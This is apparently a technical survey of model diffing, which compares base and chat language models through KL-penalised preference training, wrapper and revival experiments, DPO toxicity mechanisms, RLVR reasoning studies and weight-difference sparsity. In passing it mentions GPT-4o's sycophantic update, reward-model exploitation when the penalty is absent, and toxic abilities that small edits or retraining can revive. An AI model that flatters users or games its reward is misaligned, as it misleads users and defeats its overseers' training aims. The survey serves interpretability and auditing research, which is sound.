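# Model diffing between base and chat language models

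## Base models, chat models and three accounts of what tuning changes

Model diffing is the study of how two related neural networks differ internally. A typical pair is a base language model, which has only learned to continue text, and the chat model that its developers made from it by further training. The chat model answers questions, declines some requests and speaks as an assistant, none of which the base model does reliably. Researchers compare the two models' weights and internal states to find out whether these behaviors depend on new mechanisms or on mechanisms the base model already had, used in a new way.

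### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behavior, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a chat model respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, wrote two sentences about Bush and his terms of office, then stopped.

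Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The examples follow a fixed layout in which special template tokens mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. Preference training comes next. People or other models compare answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, a network that scores any answer, to these judgments and then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the compared pairs. Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

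The amount of data used in chat tuning varies widely. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 example conversations and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Because "chat tuning" covers such different training, a finding about one chat model may not apply to another.

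### The preference objective, and why it suggests small changes

RLHF does not simply maximize reward. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another:

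$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how much more probable the answers written by the model in training are under that model than under the starting model, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over many answers. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and large when the model in training often writes answers that the starting model would almost never write. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

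Developers accept this trade-off because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\star}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

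The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model under this objective is the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted according to its reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as a generalized Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. For example, suppose the starting model declines a certain request one time in ten, and declining earns one point more than complying. With β at 0.5, the odds of declining rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the new model declines about 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the new model almost always declines. Any answer with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability in the new one, whatever its reward.

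So there is reason to expect preference training to promote what was already there, but the argument applies only to the model's answers. The penalty does not apply to weights or internal states, and two models can give nearly the same probabilities while computing them differently. The frozen copy is also usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty does not limit how far fine-tuning moved the model from the base model. Practical algorithms also only approximate the exact solution.

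Reinforcement learning may keep a model near its starting point even without an explicit penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor* (2025), compared four training methods on science questions. The methods that trained on the model's own fresh answers reached the same accuracy as those using a fixed data set, with a smaller KL divergence from the base model. Lambert's intuition is that a model mostly samples answers to which it already assigns fairly high probability, so each update changes it only slightly. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), however, separately varied the source of the training text and the learning rate (the size of each training step) in experiments where Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models learned from stronger ones. The learning rate governed how much the models forgot and how sparse the weight changes were. A small change may therefore result from a low learning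 rate rather than from preference training itself.

### What there is to compare inside

These models are transformers, which have a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every token position the network keeps a vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions but never from later ones. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. Laubrock (2026) concludes in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then a question about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions that follow the text. In a chat model, those positions include template tokens, so they are a natural place to look for the effects of tuning.

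Much of the work assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, called features. The further a vector extends along a feature, the more strongly the concept is present. To look for a concept chosen in advance, researchers train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to distinguish, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the internal state contains this information, but not whether the model uses it.

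Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody has named beforehand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the reasoning behind them: a network can hold more features than its vectors have dimensions, provided that few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes how active each dictionary entry, or latent, is, and its decoder holds the direction for which that latent stands. (A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once.)

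A latent is only an estimate of a feature, and sometimes a poor one. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced internal states of GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, its text prediction fell to the level of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. They also report that dictionaries trained on pretraining text generally lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text have one. So if a base model's dictionary has no refusal latent, the cause may be the dictionary's training text rather than the model.

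Researchers use two kinds of intervention to test how a model's internal states affect its output. In steering, they add a direction to the internal states, or subtract it, and observe how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace internal states in one run with those from another run or another model. A base model and its chat model are well suited to patching because they have the same layers and dimensions.

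### Where model diffing came from

After an update, programmers usually review only the changed lines, which they find with a diff tool, instead of rereading the whole program. According to Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the Clarity Team at OpenAI first posed the same problem for neural networks in 2018, and Chris Olah, a member of that team, presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Earlier researchers had compared networks by plugging the internal states of one into the layers of another, or by scoring the overall similarity of their representations, but a safety reviewer cannot tell from an overall score which concept has changed.

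Model diffing is attractive because it gives an auditor less to examine. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws, whereas a programmer checking an update might read only the fifty lines that changed. Its example is the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. Anthropic suggests that comparing the update with the previous version might have flagged the change before release, though nobody ran that test. Lindsey and colleagues also see a reason to study tuning in particular, because in many theoretical arguments about AI risk the danger comes from fine-tuned models, especially those tuned with reinforcement learning.

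Model diffing works best if tuning changes little in the model. Even then, it can produce a long list of differences. Anthropic warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement of the idea that tuning changes little is in *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches the model which of the formats it has already seen to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen conversations, with no preference training, and had crowd workers compare its answers with those of other systems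 on 300 prompts. The workers rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malevolent, with replies that partly or fully refused, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and recorded where it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly matters of style, such as "However" or "Thank", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The models' choices differed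 most early in the answer. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results. Lin and colleagues then gave base models a system prompt and three example conversations before each question. With these prompts, Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b matched or surpassed their tuned versions on the paper's tests.

These results show how much a base model can do with the right context, but they are weaker evidence about what tuning does. At every position, the base model was given the chat model's own preceding words, and an answer that already begins with an apology is easy to continue as a refusal. Counting tokens also gives "sorry" the same weight as a comma, although that one token may determine whether the user gets help. Neither group examined the models' internals.

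Later work has narrowed the claim. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the superficial part of what their aligned versions had learned. This was enough for safety and avoiding toxic text, but the base models still fell short of the aligned versions on mathematical word problems and a test of truthfulness. Lambert rejects the hypothesis for heavily trained models, because reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on a range of other reasoning tests. For lighter training recipes, he accepts the related view that tuning draws out abilities the base model already has.

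Part of the dispute arose because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague terms. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced them with the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that this program is short for many difficult tasks. With models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, they found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong performance on some tasks. However, getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. By this measure, pretraining makes the ability accessible, and post-training shortens the program needed to access it. The measure does not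 show how this happens inside the network.

### Three accounts of one refusal

When a user asks how to build a bomb, the base model may continue with instructions or with more questions of the same sort. The chat model declines. There are three broad accounts of how tuning produced this difference.

On the output filter account, the chat model still computes what the base model computed, including how the instructions would continue, and tuning has changed only the step that turns this computation into words. Experimenters often call the added filter a "wrapper", a term from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023).

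On the selection account, the base model already had concepts of harm and of declining, both learned from human writing. Tuning kept these concepts and changed which of them the network uses, when, and how strongly. For example, the concept of declining went from weak to strong at the start of a reply to a harmful request.

On the reorganization account, tuning changes the concepts themselves. The chat model's concept of a harmful request may group things that the base model kept separate, or its concept of declining may now be linked to a concept of the assistant and its values. Lindsey and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in Claude 3 Sonnet. Among the features it shared with its base model, a few thousand pointed in unrelated or opposed directions in the two models. They suspected that the tuned model was using old concepts in a new way, but did not investigate further.

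Selection and reorganization are not sharply distinct, because a change in when a concept becomes active can count as either. A workable rule is to call the change selection if a feature responds more strongly or more often to the kinds of input that already activated it in the base model, and reorganization if it responds to a new kind.

| | Output filter | Selection | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
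| Weights | Small changes, mostly near the output | Small changes in the parts that switch features on and off | Changes in the layers that build the concepts |
| Features | Same features, active on the same inputs | Same features, active at different times or strengths | New features, or old ones with new triggers or links |
| Layers | The chat model's late layers work on the base model's earlier states | The late layers need altered earlier states | The late layers need altered earlier states |
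| Old behavior | Returns after brief retraining or removal of the filter | Returns when the selected features go back to their old strength | Returns slowly or in part |

Some of these predictions separate the accounts better than others. The size of the weight change is the weakest evidence, because a small change in the right place can redirect a large computation and the size depends partly on the learning rate. Quick recovery of an old behavior counts against thorough reorganization, but it is equally consistent with a filter and a shift in selection.

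Swapping layers between models gives a better test of the output filter account. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Yifan Zhou (2026) ran the late layers of tuned models on the earlier states of their base model. Late layers that keep their effect there work like a filter, but a loss of effect means that tuning must have changed something further upstream. Among models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers of a mathematics model kept their effect, while those of several instruction-following models lost much of theirs. This test cannot distinguish selection from reorganization, so researchers have to compare the features themselves, despite the weaknesses of the dictionaries used to estimate them.

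Different accounts may apply to different behaviors in the same model. Tuning could put a filter on bomb-making instructions, strengthen an existing tendency to agree with the user, and build a new concept of the assistant. Tuning can also affect parts of a single behavior differently. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined how a model comes to repeat a user's wrong answer, and found the mechanism already present in the base model. Post-training left the retrieval of the correct answer almost unchanged, but more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest early attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion.

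## Experiments in which the old capability survives under fine-tuning

The word "wrapper" comes from experiments on models much simpler than chatbots. Nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do before fine-tuning, so it is hard to say what fine-tuning removed. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by giving small transformers abilities they had specified themselves, then fine-tuning the models to do something slightly different.

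### Counting letters

The main task was counting. In one set-up, the researchers trained a small transformer on strings of letters from a formal grammar. Each string began with tokens that specified the task, such as counting a particular letter. In pretraining, the model learned to count the letter a and, in varying proportions, b and c. Fine-tuning then trained it to count only b. In another set-up, they used the Tracr library to compile the counting program directly into a transformer's weights, so they knew the original mechanism exactly.

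Some of the fine-tuning strings contained a shortcut: they had exactly one more b than a, so a model that could already count a's could get the right answer by adding one. The experiments varied how many strings had this property, and what share of the counting examples in pretraining involved counting b's, from 0.1% to 30%. Fine-tuning used a learning rate ten or a hundred times lower than pretraining.

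Models with almost no practice at counting b's learned the shortcut. These tuned models compute $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the original ability to count a's and $g$ adds one. A linear readout can recover $f$ from some layer of the network. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper, and in such cases they could often trace it to specific neurons or layers in the later half of the network.

To locate the wrapper, they searched the tuned models for the neurons whose removal most improved the old skill. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a's and also lowered their accuracy on b. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the tuned models' internal states in most conditions. The exception was a model that had little practice at b and was tuned at the higher learning rate.

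They then retrained the tuned models on the original task of counting a's, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had lasted 10,000 steps. Models with plenty of earlier practice counting b's counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with almost no such practice, which had learned a wrapper, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's, and never a's, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

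These step counts fit poorly with the idea that quick revival indicates a wrapper. The capability revived fastest in models that needed no wrapper because they already had an ability suited to the new task. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplified the use of that ability, which is the selection account. The models with the clearest wrappers were only a third faster than the comparison model by step count.

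The researchers also checked their findings on language models trained on TinyStories, a data set of short English stories. They pretrained these models to include features such as a plot twist on request, then used three methods to fine-tune them to stop writing twists. Probes could still detect the twist feature in the models' internal states. After the most effective method, a classifier found twists in 12% of stories, the same share as for a control model pretrained without twists. Thirty steps of retraining at the higher learning rate raised this to 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The other two methods had left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so retraining had less to restore.

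The wrapper also resulted partly from the design of the counting task. With the shortcut available, the easiest way to succeed was to add something small to the old skill, and low learning rates discouraged larger changes. Training the compiled models at a higher learning rate and without the shortcut did change which letters their attention heads attended to. It is unclear what the corresponding shortcut would be in chat tuning, and none of these models had any preference training.

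### Less toxic text from almost the same weights

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO, a preference method, to make the small language model GPT-2 medium (about 355 million parameters) produce less toxic text.

Their analysis concerns the MLPs, the blocks of neurons that follow the attention heads in each layer. Every neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly the neuron activates, and a value vector $v_i$, which the neuron adds to the residual stream $x$ in proportion to that activation:

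$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 of these neurons in each.

To find the neurons that promote toxic text, the researchers trained a linear probe on about 560,000 comments labeled as toxic or not. They picked out the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The top ones raised the probability of swear words, insults and sexual terms. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's state cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

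DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version (1 means the same direction). However, the residual stream reaching the toxic neurons had shifted away from the region in which their key vectors respond, so the neurons activated less.

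The shift came from many small weight changes in earlier layers. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative value instead of zero. DPO had moved the value vectors of many inactive neurons slightly in the direction opposite to the shift. Multiplying by the negative activations reversed the direction of these changes, so together they produced the shift.

Lee and colleagues reversed the effect by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised the toxicity score back to 0.458, about where it had started. This resembles the pruning result of Jain and colleagues, but here the change happens before the toxic neurons and affects how strongly they activate, as the selection account predicts, with no filter at the output. Lee and colleagues note this difference themselves, and conjecture that the KL penalty favors small changes everywhere over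 large changes in a few late layers.

Their design may favor the toxic neurons as an explanation, because they generated the toxic half of each training pair by pushing GPT-2 along the same probe direction they used to pick out those neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain in GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In each untuned model, they changed only the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their average values in the DPO-tuned version. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma.

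The rest of the effect was spread across the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, for a small net reduction. Some neurons helped by activating less along the toxic direction, others by activating more along its opposite. When Yang and colleagues patched in the new activations of every neuron that had moved away from toxicity, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in the other two models. This explains less than it seems to, because the patched neurons were all chosen for having moved the right way, and in Llama there were about 240,000 of them. Their other test is more convincing because it used nothing from the tuned models. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on how the neuron's value vector lined up with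 the probe. Toxicity fell at least as far as under DPO in all four models, though text quality got somewhat worse.

The two papers are compatible. A tenfold boost to neurons that promote swearing might make almost any version of GPT-2 swear, so the reversal shows that these neurons still work. It does not show that DPO had reduced toxicity by making them less active, and the patching results suggest that this accounted for only a minor part of the reduction. Yang and colleagues still describe the harmful abilities as "thinly masked" and expect that small disturbances anywhere in the network could bring them back. Their results support "thinly" better than "masked", since they found no separate mechanism covering the old one.

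### A circuit that tuning strengthened

Fine-tuning can also preserve an old mechanism and improve it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024) gave Llama-7B short texts that placed objects in seven lettered boxes, and had it complete a sentence about what one box contained. The base model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Vicuna-7B, a version tuned on user conversations, scored 67%. Two versions tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, scored 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task.

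The researchers first looked for the circuit, the set of components that carries out the task. They replaced the signal along one path between components at a time with the signal from a scrambled text, and kept the paths where this most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 attention heads remained. Some of these heads collect information about the structure of the text. Others use it to compute the right object's position in the list and pass that position to the last token, where a final group of heads uses it to retrieve the object.

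With every other head's output replaced by its average, the 72 heads preserved all of Llama's accuracy, 97% of Vicuna's and 88–89% of the arithmetic models'. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero.

To find out where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues gave Llama and a version fine-tuned on arithmetic the same text, then inserted the outputs of the fine-tuned model's attention heads into Llama. Patching only the heads that retrieve the object raised Llama's performance to the fine-tuned model's level. This could work only if fine-tuning had kept the two models' internal representations compatible, which was not guaranteed.

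So tuning had strengthened and enlarged a mechanism that the base model already had. When the researchers searched for the circuit from scratch in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including almost all of the original ones. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones, but a circuit more than twice the size is hard to call a thin wrapper. Vicuna is the relevant model for chat tuning. It had barely improved at the task, so its result shows little more than that the circuit was preserved.

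### From revival to a thin wrapper

A revival experiment measures how much retraining, or how large an edit, it takes to restore an old behavior. If the behavior returns quickly, the parts of the model that produced it were still present and usable. A quick return doesn't show what else training added, because a model could learn an elaborate new concept of the assistant, keep all of its old mechanisms for continuing text, and still return to its old behavior within a hundred steps.

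The quick return of an old capability therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning added a filter or shifted selection. It is also compatible with a thorough reorganization, if tuning added the new links beside the old ones. The capability should return slowly only if training overwrote the old parts, so these experiments count only against overwriting.

The comparison also needs a control, because a capable model learns many things quickly whether or not it once knew them. Jain and colleagues could compare their story models with one that had never seen a twist, and that control went from 12% to 31% in thirty steps. For a large chat model, the equivalent control would require pretraining a second model without the behavior, which is expensive.

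The pruning result is better evidence for a wrapper than the revival result. Deleting a few neurons restored the old skill and removed the new one, so the change from fine-tuning was small and separable. The distributed shifts in the toxicity experiments were not both small and separable.

A complementary approach is to start from the base model and test how small a change is enough to produce the new behavior. If steering the model along a direction it already has is enough, fine-tuning needed to add little. Most recent work of this kind studies reasoning, where the models are larger but the reward comes from checkable answers instead of preference judgments, so the results apply to preference training only by analogy.

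### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning ability?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks with checkable answers, often raises scores substantially. Either the model has learned new ways to reason, or it now reliably produces reasoning that the base model produced only occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 1%, that chance is 1% for a single attempt and about 92% for 256. A large $k$ therefore reveals abilities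 that an ordinary test would usually miss.

The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k=128$. Lucky guesses do not account for this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest word problems it had solved in one set, they found valid reasoning for 24 of them. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Adding a small KL penalty did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve, since pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

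Yue and colleagues conclude that the training draws on reasoning the base model already had and makes some of it harder to reach. They also report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

The fall in pass@256 may be a poor measure of what a model has learned. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that once a model has solved a problem, further training on it does almost nothing for pass@256 and can lower it. The paper tracked individual problems through training and found that some initially unsolvable ones became solvable while a growing number of others stopped being solvable, so losses on some problems can hide gains on others. When the model was updated only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult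 benchmarks.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without an outside source of exploration, RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model's distribution contains. This is close to the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, in which an answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero. But a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability, so its distribution can contain a solution that it would write only once in a billion attempts, which is too rare to matter to users.

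Artificial tasks let experimenters control what a model has learned beforehand. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies to study two skills, recalling facts stored in the weights and using facts given in the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught models to combine the skills, but only if supervised fine-tuning had first taught each one separately. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on single insertions or deletions helped little or not at all with tasks that interleaved them, but training on the interleaved tasks did help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that staged reinforcement learning brought a model to a 100% pass rate on a family of synthetic problems built to require new strategies.

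These results make it hard to defend the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing. It seems to add mostly new combinations of existing skills, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly concludes that training sharpens the model's choices where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behavior near the limit of what the base model can do.

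Scale may matter too. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. They describe an early phase when the model became able to solve a wider range of problems, then a long phase when it became more reliable within that range. But they also describe the early phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which suggests that the abilities were already present. Test scores alone cannot show whether training created these abilities or unlocked them.

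### Inside the reasoning models

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from all stages of a training run on mathematics, so that each latent represented the same direction throughout. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was already a chat model. Only about ten latents changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The latents that grew stronger mostly represented paragraph breaks, the start of a new step, mathematical delimiters and arithmetic operators.

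The researchers then added these directions to the starting model at layer 27. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after the actual training. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so a good part of the apparent gain came from formatting. Of the recent results, this one comes closest to the output filter account. The pattern did not hold with longer training, as another 2,000 steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

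In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the difference between a base model and a reasoning model from a few parts. The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where their next-token predictions differ, a very small sparse autoencoder classifies what the reasoning model is doing, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The researchers then add a vector for that kind of step to the base model's residual stream.

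For four models trained only with reinforcement learning, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this hybrid recovered on average 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model while steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For the largest pair, it raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. On a harder set, it closed about half of the gap. Steering with random vectors instead of the learned ones made the base model worse.

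The hybrid relied heavily on the reasoning model, which determined where to steer the base model and toward what, and whose next tokens the researchers had used to fit the vectors. With the same help, the hybrid recovered much less, 11% on average, for four models that had learned by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation installs new ones, though they acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right vectors. Behavioral evidence from Yue and colleagues supports the same inference. A 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every $k$ they tried.

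Chat models also learn by imitation during supervised fine-tuning. If the distinction carries over to them, preference training could mostly select among existing mechanisms, even though the chat model contains some that its base model lacked.

Fine-tuning may give an old representation a new role. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A direction computed from the base model's activations was about as effective at making the reasoning model backtrack as one computed from the reasoning model. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues had more success at steering base models, perhaps because they optimized their vectors for the effect on the base model's output instead of computing them from its activations. In the backtracking case,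 tuning seems to have kept the direction and connected it to a new behavior. This is a modest form of reorganization, because it goes beyond using an old feature more often.

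## What the weight differences show

The most direct way to compare a base model with its chat model is to subtract one set of weights from the other. This needs no prompts and no dictionary of features. For each weight matrix, the update is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{start}}$$

A weight difference can be measured from the base model or from a later stage of training. If a chat model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, each stage has its own weight difference, and the two add up to the full difference between the chat model and the base model.

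### Size, sparsity and rank

The usual measure of an update's size is its Frobenius norm, $\|\Delta W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The update's sparsity is the share of its entries that are zero because training left those weights unchanged. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which it can move a layer's output. A rank-1 update can move the output only along a single line, whatever the input.

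Singular value decomposition splits an update into rank-1 pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$, its singular value. When the layer receives a vector $x$, the piece adds $\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$ to the output. It therefore changes the output only when $x$ has a component along $v_i$, and the change is always along $u_i$. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the squares of the singular values add up to the square of the Frobenius norm.

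It is easy to confuse a sparse update with a low-rank one. Here are two 4×4 updates:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0&0&0\\0&0.01&0&0\\0&0&0.01&0\\0&0&0&0.01\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

Matrix $A$ is 75% zeros but has rank 4, with four singular values of 0.01. Matrix $B$ has no zeros but has rank 1, because its rows are identical, and its one nonzero singular value is 0.04. If every entry of the input is 1, $A$ adds 0.01 to each output while $B$ adds 0.04, because the small changes in each row of $B$ add together.

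### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning and DPO

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use to include DPO and other preference methods. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged, even though it was trained directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps.

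The contrast appears within a single model, Tülu 3 8B. Supervised fine-tuning left 6.8% of the base model's weights unchanged. DPO then left 81.4% of the fine-tuned weights unchanged, or 76.0% under a much stricter test of equality. The DPO updates still had 99.8% of the maximum rank on average, so, like matrix $A$, they changed few entries but spanned almost every direction.

Only the DPO stage's changes are sparse. Supervised fine-tuning had already changed over 90% of the weights, so the full difference between the base model and the chat model is dense. The location of DPO's changes is more informative than their sparsity. DPO changed a similar share of weights in every layer, though it hardly changed the small normalization parameters, whereas the simplest version of the output filter account predicts changes mostly near the output.

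Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated DPO while freezing every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The new model scored slightly higher on average than the model from the first run (41.9 against 40.3 on five tests), and 94.0% of its weights matched that model's to within 0.00001. The frozen weights were bound to match, which makes the 94.0% less striking. The scores show that this run could perform as well as the first without changing the frozen weights.

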